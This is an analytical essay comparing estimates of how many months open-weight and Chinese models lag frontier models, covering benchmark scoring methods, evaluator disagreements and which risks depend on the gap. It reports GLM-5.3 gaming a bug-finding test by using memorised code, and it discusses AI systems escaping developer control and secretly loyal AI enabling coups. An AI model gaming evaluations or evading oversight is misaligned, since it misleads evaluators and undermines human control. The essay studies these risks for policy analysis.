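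The ECI has no natural zero either. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, whereas GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" in its *FAQ*. Ho and colleagues tried to give their scores meaning by comparing them with METR's time horizons, and found that the scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon.

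Preference leaderboards such as Arena use nearly the same mathematics as CAISI. Arena first used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it now uses the closely related Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have scores sA and sB, the odds that voters prefer A are e^(sA − sB), which is CAISI's formula with an opponent in place of a task. Arena fixes the scale by assigning a score of 1,114 to an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025).

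Arena scores are harder than IRT scores to turn into absolute results, because Arena only compares models with each other. If every model became much more useful and voters' preferences between them stayed the same, no score would change.

Giving each model a single score also implies that odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, A's odds of beating C should be 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). The rule held well for unrelated models but not for versions of the same model, where the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. Different sizes of a model also deviated from the rule. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

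This error matters most to a company comparing a new model with its own previous one. In comparisons between companies, the problem is instead that the leaders can be almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing a very small number of votes can change which model is first.

### From points to months

To estimate a lag, evaluators plot the leaders' scores against their release dates and fit a trend line. They find the date when the line reached the follower's score, then count the months from that date to the follower's release.

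Evaluators can also find an earlier model that the trailing developer's model matches in capability, then count the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cyber, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber.

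When the trend line is straight, the lag equals the gap in points divided by the number of points the leaders gain per month. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, though others dispute this figure. If GPT-5.5 was on the trend line, a 460-point gap over eight months would mean that the leaders were gaining about 58 points a month, which would multiply their odds by 1.4 each month.

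GPT-5.5 was probably well above the line, though. Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, scored 999. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which means odds of about 3 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 for GPT-5.5. A time lag barely reflects a jump this large, because it depends on when the leaders passed the follower's level and leaves out most of their progress since then.

A developer's lag in time can also change because the leaders speed up or slow down. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.35 of their units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. A gap of 0.35 units therefore equalled a year of progress at the earlier rate but only about six months at the later one. The lag would halve even though the follower was just as far behind in capability.

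A follower's lag in months can shrink while the ratio of the leaders' time horizon to its own grows. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every d months, a follower that is L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/d). A follower that is 10 months behind when the doubling time is 7 months trails by a factor of 2.7. If the lag falls to 8 months but the doubling time falls to 4, the factor rises to 4. The follower would need to cut its lag to 5.7 months to keep the factor at 2.7.

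This may have happened with open-weight models. Their lag in cyber was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, and UK AISI now puts it at four to seven months. METR's data suggest that the doubling time of the time horizon fell from seven months to four during 2024. If it was four months from the start of 2025 onward, the leaders' advantage fell from a factor of 2.8–5.7 to a factor of 2.0–3.4. If it was still seven months at the start of 2025, the advantage grew from a factor of 1.8–2.7 to a factor of 2.0–3.4. The shorter lag alone can't show whether open-weight models were catching up in this sense.

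### Is capability a single quantity?

These overall scores all treat capability as one number, although a model can be good at programming and bad at interpreting images. Plenty of evidence indicates that one number captures much of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on every pair of major benchmarks were positively correlated, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04, a figure that may come from as few as five models.

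*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested in two ways how many factors underlie benchmark scores, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Zhu first applied a standard statistical rule to the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks and found only one factor. Zhu then hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, but one did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

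The single factor looks so strong in Zhu's results because it closely tracks release date, and newer models beat older ones at almost everything. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from about 75% to 60%. One number therefore separates a 2024 model from a 2026 model better than it separates two rivals released in the same month, because the rivals' particular strengths make up more of the difference between them.

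Ho and colleagues found that developers' models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Another analysis of much the same data found a second factor, which its author named "Claudiness", that combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. An overall gap is a reasonable summary of broad progress, but someone worried about cyberattacks should use the gap in cyber. For GLM-5.2, they would have planned for a lag of four months instead of six.

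### Do the intervals mean anything?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, more fundamentally, that tests can show which of two models is better but not how much better. The spacing between models comes from the S-shaped curve σ, which statisticians choose largely by convention. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

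Epoch AI disagrees, at least in theory. Its FAQ describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. The essay is more persuasive here, because no one can tell from the scores that the two steps are equal without first assuming the shape of the curve.

CAISI's scale is easier to defend because a given difference in points means the same ratio of odds on every task. But this holds only if all tasks have the same slope, and Epoch AI's estimates for WeirdML and ARC-AGI suggest that slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Even with equal slopes, the odds apply only to tasks like those in the benchmarks. The scale can then support the claim that GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving such a task, but not that GPT-5.5 is 14 times as capable.

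Ratios of time horizons need the same caution. The essay points out that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress before it. The factors of 2.7 and 4 in the lag example also compare task lengths, not capability in general.

This objection applies less to lags than to gaps in points or odds. Matching GLM-5.2 to an older model with the same score requires only that the scores rank models correctly, so stretching part of the scale wouldn't change the match. Lags estimated from a trend line are less robust, because stretching the scale bends the line. This is a good reason for evaluators to name the matching model whenever they report a lag.

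The objection also casts some doubt on the acceleration in 2024. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and more of them test mathematics and coding, which newer models are especially good at. Both changes could make steady progress look faster. The essay suggests that METR's tasks may have a similar flaw, which would make the agreement between METR and the ECI weaker confirmation than it seems. The evidence is far from conclusive, by the essay's own account, but if the acceleration is partly an artefact, shorter lags are more likely to mean that followers really are catching up.

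### Many questions, few test-takers

Exam designers can try out each question on thousands of people, but AI evaluators have only dozens of models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) fitted the same one-parameter model to the results of 69 AI models on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a science test, and of 55 AI models on another benchmark with 350 questions. CAISI had 35 AI models, and SWE-Bench Verified alone has 489 tasks.

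*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating IRT models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes couldn't handle benchmarks with very many questions. The methods that could gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

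CAISI's simple formula reduces the risk. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tried versions of IRT with extra parameters, such as one for guessing, and found that they often gave unstable estimates because different parameters could explain the same poor performance. With the one-parameter version, the difficulty ranking of the questions changed little even when the fit used only a quarter of the models.

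The choice of version can also change the ranking. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when IRT replaced plain accuracy, because IRT gave more credit for hard questions. CAISI's version can't reorder models in this way if they are all tested on the same tasks, since each model's rank then depends only on its weighted number of correct answers. CAISI's capability estimates are also more reliable than its difficulty estimates, because it can test each model on hundreds of tasks but each task on at most 35 models.

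This stability requires assuming that all tasks have equal slopes, and CAISI's margin of 28 points doesn't cover the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in guidance published by NIST, recommend explicit statistical models partly because evaluators can use them to learn how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. CAISI could do this by publishing its statistical model's predicted score for each AI model on each benchmark beside the actual score. Ho and colleagues did so for their index, and their predictions explained on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

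## Why do estimates of the same gap disagree?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and by July there were three different estimates of how far behind it was. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. UK AISI found that on narrow cyber tasks, each testing one skill, V4 Pro did about as well as a five-month-old model. CAISI tested it in five domains and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

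Other estimates compare whole groups of models. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does the same with a cyber version of the index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates lags from Artificial Analysis's index. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons.

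| Follower | Source | Date | Measure | Comparator | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | May 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
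| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models | 6–7 |
| Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | Best closed models | 4 |
| Best open-weight models | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | METR time horizon | Trend in closed models | 4.4 |
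| Best open-weight models | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | Best closed models | 4–6 |
| Best open-weight models | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | Best closed models | 8–10 |
| Best Chinese models | Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Epoch AI's general index | Best US models | 7 |

### Which tasks count

Most of V4 Pro's lag comes from three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table. It scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges, 16 below on the coding test PortBench (44% against 60%), and 17 below on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles. On the other six, DeepSeek's description of V4 Pro as about two months behind looks fair. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and trailed by one point on the science test GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%) and by five on the software problems in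 SWE-Bench Verified.

The overall lag depends on how much weight each domain gets. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark it reported, so that one set of puzzles probably made up a fifth of the total. There is no correct weight for puzzles, and someone choosing a model to answer science questions could reasonably ignore them.

The set of benchmarks also changed between evaluations. The 15 that CAISI used for GLM-5.2's overall score in July include ExploitBench, which wasn't in the May table, but not ARC-AGI-2. The July table has scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. The two models were within about two points of each other on all of these except the hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 led by 39% to 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5. Some of the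 apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may come from leaving out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Rescoring both models on the benchmarks common to the two evaluations would show how much.

An earlier Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, had even more uneven results. CAISI evaluated it in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI gave no lag in months, but the scores suggest different lags on different tests. On one mathematics test, K2 Thinking scored 93%, slightly above the 92% of GPT-5, which was three months older. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, it scored 40%, far below GPT-5's 74% and also below the 47% of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single "distance" because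 a single number doesn't show which capabilities the models have.

Within cyber, the British and American findings are closer than the table suggests. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read the UK results more cautiously than UK AISI did. He placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which means a lag of five to eight months. V4 Pro also did worse on UK AISI's simulated corporate network than a model released seven months before it. The two institutes tested GLM-5.2 on different cyber tasks, and both matched it with Opus 4.6.

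### Public and held-out tests

Developers may train on a public benchmark's questions by accident, or they may tune a model to do well on that type of question. A held-out benchmark, which the evaluator keeps private, makes both much harder.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged almost twice as far behind closed models on private benchmarks as on public ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of score levels, usually five points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open model reaching it. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which level crossings to trust, and the human analysts overruled it in several cases.

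The difference could mean that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, as Clark suspected of Kimi K3. But private benchmarks also tend to test different skills. All three of the analysis's reasoning benchmarks are private, so it can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of reasoning. CAISI's results for V4 Pro don't isolate the effect of secrecy either. The gap on the public hacking challenges was nearly as large as the gap on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which were held out. On most of the public tests where V4 Pro did well, every leading model scored at least 90%, so those tests could hardly have shown a large gap.

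Coding allows a better comparison because it has public and private tests of broadly similar work. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware reported that when the company vals.ai ran all three models on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same software, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7. But on the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored in May. Z.ai's claim was therefore roughly right only for the public test. This is decent evidence that keeping a test private affects the measured gap, although the two tests involve different tasks.

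Memorisation can also make a model seem better at finding vulnerabilities than it is. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version to find the flaw. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, but Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. Memorisation therefore inflates absolute results on such tests, and it distorts the gap only if some models rely on it more than others.

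Private tests can overstate the gap as well. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model elsewhere. *How far behind are open models?* notes that any leak of ARC-AGI's semi-private questions would therefore favour the closed models. CAISI likewise reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled. There is no sign that the US developers trained on its tasks, but if the questions leaked, the US lead would look too large.

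### Prompts, budgets and servers

A small change in prompting can change the estimated gap by months. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on one of these tests, close to the 100% of GPT-5.5, which was two months older. A score 5–10% lower would be between 89% and 94%, around the 92% that GPT-5, which was ten months older than GLM-5.2, got in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. This example exaggerates the effect on an overall score, because small differences near the top of a test can correspond to long periods. The two evaluations may also have used different prompts for GPT-5. Even so, omitting the recommended prompt would have made GLM-5.2 look considerably further behind in mathematics.

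Token budgets probably explain less of the disagreement over V4 Pro. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens for each hacking challenge and PortBench task, counting the model's output in full and discounting most of what it read. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million ordinary tokens for each of five attempts, so the budgets aren't directly comparable. But when UK AISI repeated the exercise with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, V4 Pro still matched the same closed model. CAISI didn't publish a similar check with its V4 Pro results.

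Estimates can also differ depending on who hosts the models. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes introduce faults that slightly reduce performance. *How far behind are open models?* lists this as a reason its estimated lags may be too long. CAISI ran the models itself instead of using these companies.

### How to count the months

Evaluators can get different lags from the same scores. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were eight points behind the best closed ones, which it converted into a lag of four months. It also compared this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, which could suggest a lag about twice as long.

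Estimates disagree partly because Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times, recalculates its index each time, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. An open model can therefore qualify with a clearly lower score. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The lenient rule is reasonable for finding the shortest lag that the data allow, but it favors open models when the comparison is uncertain.

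Estimates also differ in the date from which they count the lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, gives a lag of about eight months. Epoch AI instead counts from the last day on which the leading model was still within the follower's reach. If that means the follower must have the higher score, the last such day was the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the lag is five months. Epoch AI also averages the lag over every day in the period, including days when the best open model was getting old, which raises its figure.

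Evaluators can also disagree about which date to use for the leading model. Epoch AI's data list 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 but 16 April 2025 as its release date. Counting from publication instead of release adds almost four months to the lag of any follower matched with o3. Developers also use models internally before announcing them, and some models never reach the public. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason. The follower's developer has unreleased models too, so the error could partly cancel out.

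GLM-5.3 illustrates both this problem and the danger of matching models on one test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier but released only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six is well within chance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so this test alone would put the lag at about four months, shorter than the six to seven months Barry found with a broader cyber index.

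Fitting trend lines reduces the effect of lucky matches but requires assumptions about growth. In Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, each doubling for open models would cut the 4.4-month lag by 1.6 months, and they would catch up in about 11 months. Nearest-match estimates show little sign of the lag shrinking that fast, so at least one of the growth rates is probably wrong or temporary.

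The short lag that yaroslavvb found for GLM-5.2 also doesn't reflect the leaders' latest progress. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Finally, the estimates compare different groups. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For almost the same period, it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months. Both estimates can be right because some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 were American, notably Meta's Llama series.

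Price also changes the comparison. To compare costs, CAISI looked for a US model with similar performance and prices to V4 Pro, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. Its overall score of 749 was within the margin of error of V4 Pro's. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A customer with a fixed budget might conclude that DeepSeek wasn't behind. Someone who wanted to run an open model on their own hardware would see a larger gap, because the best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of Mozilla's chart.

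### Can anyone check CAISI's figure?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted CAISI's chart of a widening gap with the steadier gap on the Artificial Analysis index. The suspicion is reasonable, given CAISI's role in tracking the competition with China, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks to check whether they favour American models.

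CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro addressed such doubts in two ways. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have dropped the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

The first answer addresses cherry-picking after the results are in, but an evaluator could still commit in advance to a slanted set of benchmarks. The second answer is weaker. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so reproducing a score on it shows that the model was answering normally, but not that CAISI's software and token budget suited V4 Pro on long tasks such as PortBench, where much of the gap appeared. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores on a long task would have been more convincing.

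Evidence from outside CAISI supports its figure better than either answer does. V4 Pro was further behind on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles come from a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, than on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which is longer than CAISI's figure. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese models, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's four-month lag in cyber. It could address the remaining doubt by letting UK AISI run PortBench independently, or by publishing the tasks once it retires them.

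Others who estimate the gap have interests too. DeepSeek and Z.ai sell their models, and Anthropic sells closed ones. Mozilla's chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that the computer scientist Zhang Yaqin put the gap at two to three months.

### What remains after converting the units

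Much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight comes from how they count the gap. A stricter matching rule raises Epoch AI's figure to six months, and counting from the matched model's release would probably raise it further. The difference between UK AISI's five months and CAISI's eight comes mostly from the choice of domains and the choice of matched model, since an older model would also have been a reasonable match.

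DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month gap and CAISI's estimate of eight months differ in more than units. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 in any units, but the two models tied on science questions. Buyers and governments need to know which of these tests their own tasks more closely resemble. CAISI's figure is the better guide for unfamiliar, multi-step work.

The evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to show whether the gap is growing. The Decoder reported a widening gap based on its own reading of CAISI's chart, but CAISI wrote only that the US lead tends to be about eight months.

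Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap fell from 15% in early 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October, according to China Daily. Higher scores alone would shrink such a gap, but probably not by this much. If the leader had scored about 80% each time, its odds of success would have fallen from 1.9 times the follower's to 1.5 times and then 1.2 times. Chinese models probably did catch up on the LiveBench questions behind the latest figure, but they could still have fallen further behind on harder private tests.

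A growing lag also doesn't mean that the followers' models are becoming less useful. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

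## Which risks depend on the level of capability, and which on who is ahead?

A model can fall further behind the leaders and still become capable of serious damage. Whether its capability or its rank matters more depends on the risk. One way to find out is to hold the model's capability fixed, imagine that a rival developer's model gets much better or worse, and ask whether the expected harm changes.

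### Biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with AI has to get access to a capable model, get past its safeguards, learn what to do, obtain materials, and make and spread the agent before the authorities can respond. How a model compares with its rivals matters mainly at the start, when the attacker chooses which one to use. After that, equally good advice is as useful from the tenth-best model as from the best.

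Suppose, for illustration, that a small team's chance of carrying out an attack is 0.1% with only the internet, 1% with the second-best model and 3% with the best. The best model triples the chance that the second-best gives, but the second-best has already raised it tenfold. If the second-best model caught up, the gap would disappear, and the team would have a 3% chance with either model. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. The attacker needs only one usable model, so strong safeguards on the leading model achieve little if a weaker one is good enough and easier to misuse.

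*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours, regardless of how safe other manufacturers' aircraft are.

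Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's capabilities could lead to deaths and damage, and find the capability level at which the risk would become too high. It would then rely mainly on that capability threshold, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

The framework favours absolute results, but it also shows why they aren't enough. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. They criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that is. None of the factors they list is a competitor's score, though competitors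 do affect marginal risk. Withholding a model prevents less harm if an equally good one is free to download, but that doesn't make the public any safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, cites US assessments that North Korea has a national offensive bioweapons program but limited ability to genetically engineer biological products. He does so in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. If an AI model removed that limit, North Korea would become more dangerous even if it had the worst AI of any nuclear power. Aschenbrenner is best known for arguing that the US must stay ahead, but this part of his argument depends on the level of capability North Korea can use.

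### Cyberattack

In cybersecurity, a rival's level matters much more when the rival is the defender. Suppose a widely used program has 100 undiscovered vulnerabilities and an attacker's model can find 60 of them. If the program's maker has a better model that finds the same 60 and 20 more, and every user installs the fixes before the attack, the attacker gains nothing. If the maker has no such model, all 60 remain available to the attacker. An evaluation of the attacker's model would give the same absolute result in both cases.

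Defenders with better models than attackers usually still leave some vulnerabilities open, because different models find different vulnerabilities and many organisations take months to install updates. A clinic that never updates its software gets no protection from a better model at the software's maker, so its safety depends on attackers' absolute capability. Better bug-finding also does little to stop phishing and email fraud. Anterola and colleagues estimated that these, together with common malware, made up most of the added harm.

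One developer's lead over others can reduce the risk of cyberattacks if defenders get the leading model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders months before anyone could download an open-weight model that came close to it on ExploitBench, so the defenders had time to find and repair vulnerabilities. The same lead would increase the risk if the leading model belonged to a hostile intelligence agency.

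*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI could contribute to a catastrophe and which barriers could stop it. It concludes that the effect of automation on cybersecurity depends on the abilities of both attackers and defenders and on how the systems are built. It also warns that automated attacks could leave people too little time to understand an incident before it spreads. Kimi K3 completed its attack on a network without defenders, so the result is evidence only about the attacking side.

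### Loss of control over a system

A developer could lose control of an AI system if the system pursued something the developer didn't intend and could get around the measures meant to stop it. This risk depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do, and how good its developer's safeguards are. A better model at another company doesn't directly affect it.

The safeguards include the system's permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a model that is manageable when it needs separate authorisation for important actions can be dangerous when it has direct access to critical infrastructure. They also distinguish a system's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to try. Capability tests measure only the ability, so a high score shows that the developer needs strong safeguards but not that the system will resist them.

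Everyone could suffer from a serious loss of control over AI, whichever company or country caused it. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the competition to build the most powerful AI a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him and adds that an AI system could destabilise civilisation without being able to give one country reliable control over the others. If so, causing a catastrophe takes less capability than winning the race.

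Regulators who rely on a ranking can focus on the wrong developer. If the leader monitors its systems carefully and the company in second place doesn't, the second company may lose control of its AI first.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Power over other people depends partly on what those people have, so the gap can matter a great deal when the risk is that someone seizes power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who wants to take over a state has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this protection.

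Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could make a coup possible:

- The head of a government or army replaces human staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader.
- The leaders of an AI company build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later uses.
- A few people in a company or government have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

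Only exclusive access requires a lead over other developers. A president could replace soldiers with robots from the world's second-best supplier, as long as the robots could do the job. The risk from secret loyalties depends on whether inspectors can detect them, and therefore on how the system compares with the tools for auditing it.

Exclusive access to the leading system, even with a large lead, is dangerous only when that system is very capable. In 2019, no lead in language models would have let a company overthrow a government, because the models couldn't do enough of the work.

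The lead that matters for a coup is the gap between the best system the plotters can use and the best available to everyone who might stop them, including courts, the army, journalists and competing companies. This is also different from the gap between the US and China, since a country could be well behind in the international rankings and still have a faction with exclusive control of its best AI. Most published comparisons would not show this gap, because they cover released models and the plotters might be using one that their company had kept internal.

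The same lead in months also becomes a larger advantage when progress speeds up, so even a lead of a few months could become dangerous. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time of the time horizon from four months to one, a company six months ahead could complete tasks 64 times as long as its follower could, instead of 2.8 times as long.

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parties access to the most capable systems and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Both measures reduce any one group's advantage. But wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a system, so a policy that helps prevent a coup could make a biological attack easier. Giving the wider access only to vetted overseers would ease this conflict, but the public would then depend on those overseers.

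Similar reasoning applies between states. Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or more in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could provide one, and that a few months might be enough. Mateusz doubts this because the US was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to achieve its aims.

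### Weakened safety under competition

Competition can also make developers less careful, which increases the other risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company could cut its safety testing to release a model sooner, putting pressure on its competitors to do the same. All of them would end up spending less on safety than they would like, while their positions in the race stayed about the same. A ranking of their models would not show that every model had become riskier.

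Governments could face the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. This is a prediction about a future race, but critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

Racing also leaves developers less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that much of this research consists of evaluating risks, forecasting progress and checking whether models have goals their developers didn't intend. A developer that rushes this work is more likely to misjudge how dangerous its own system is.

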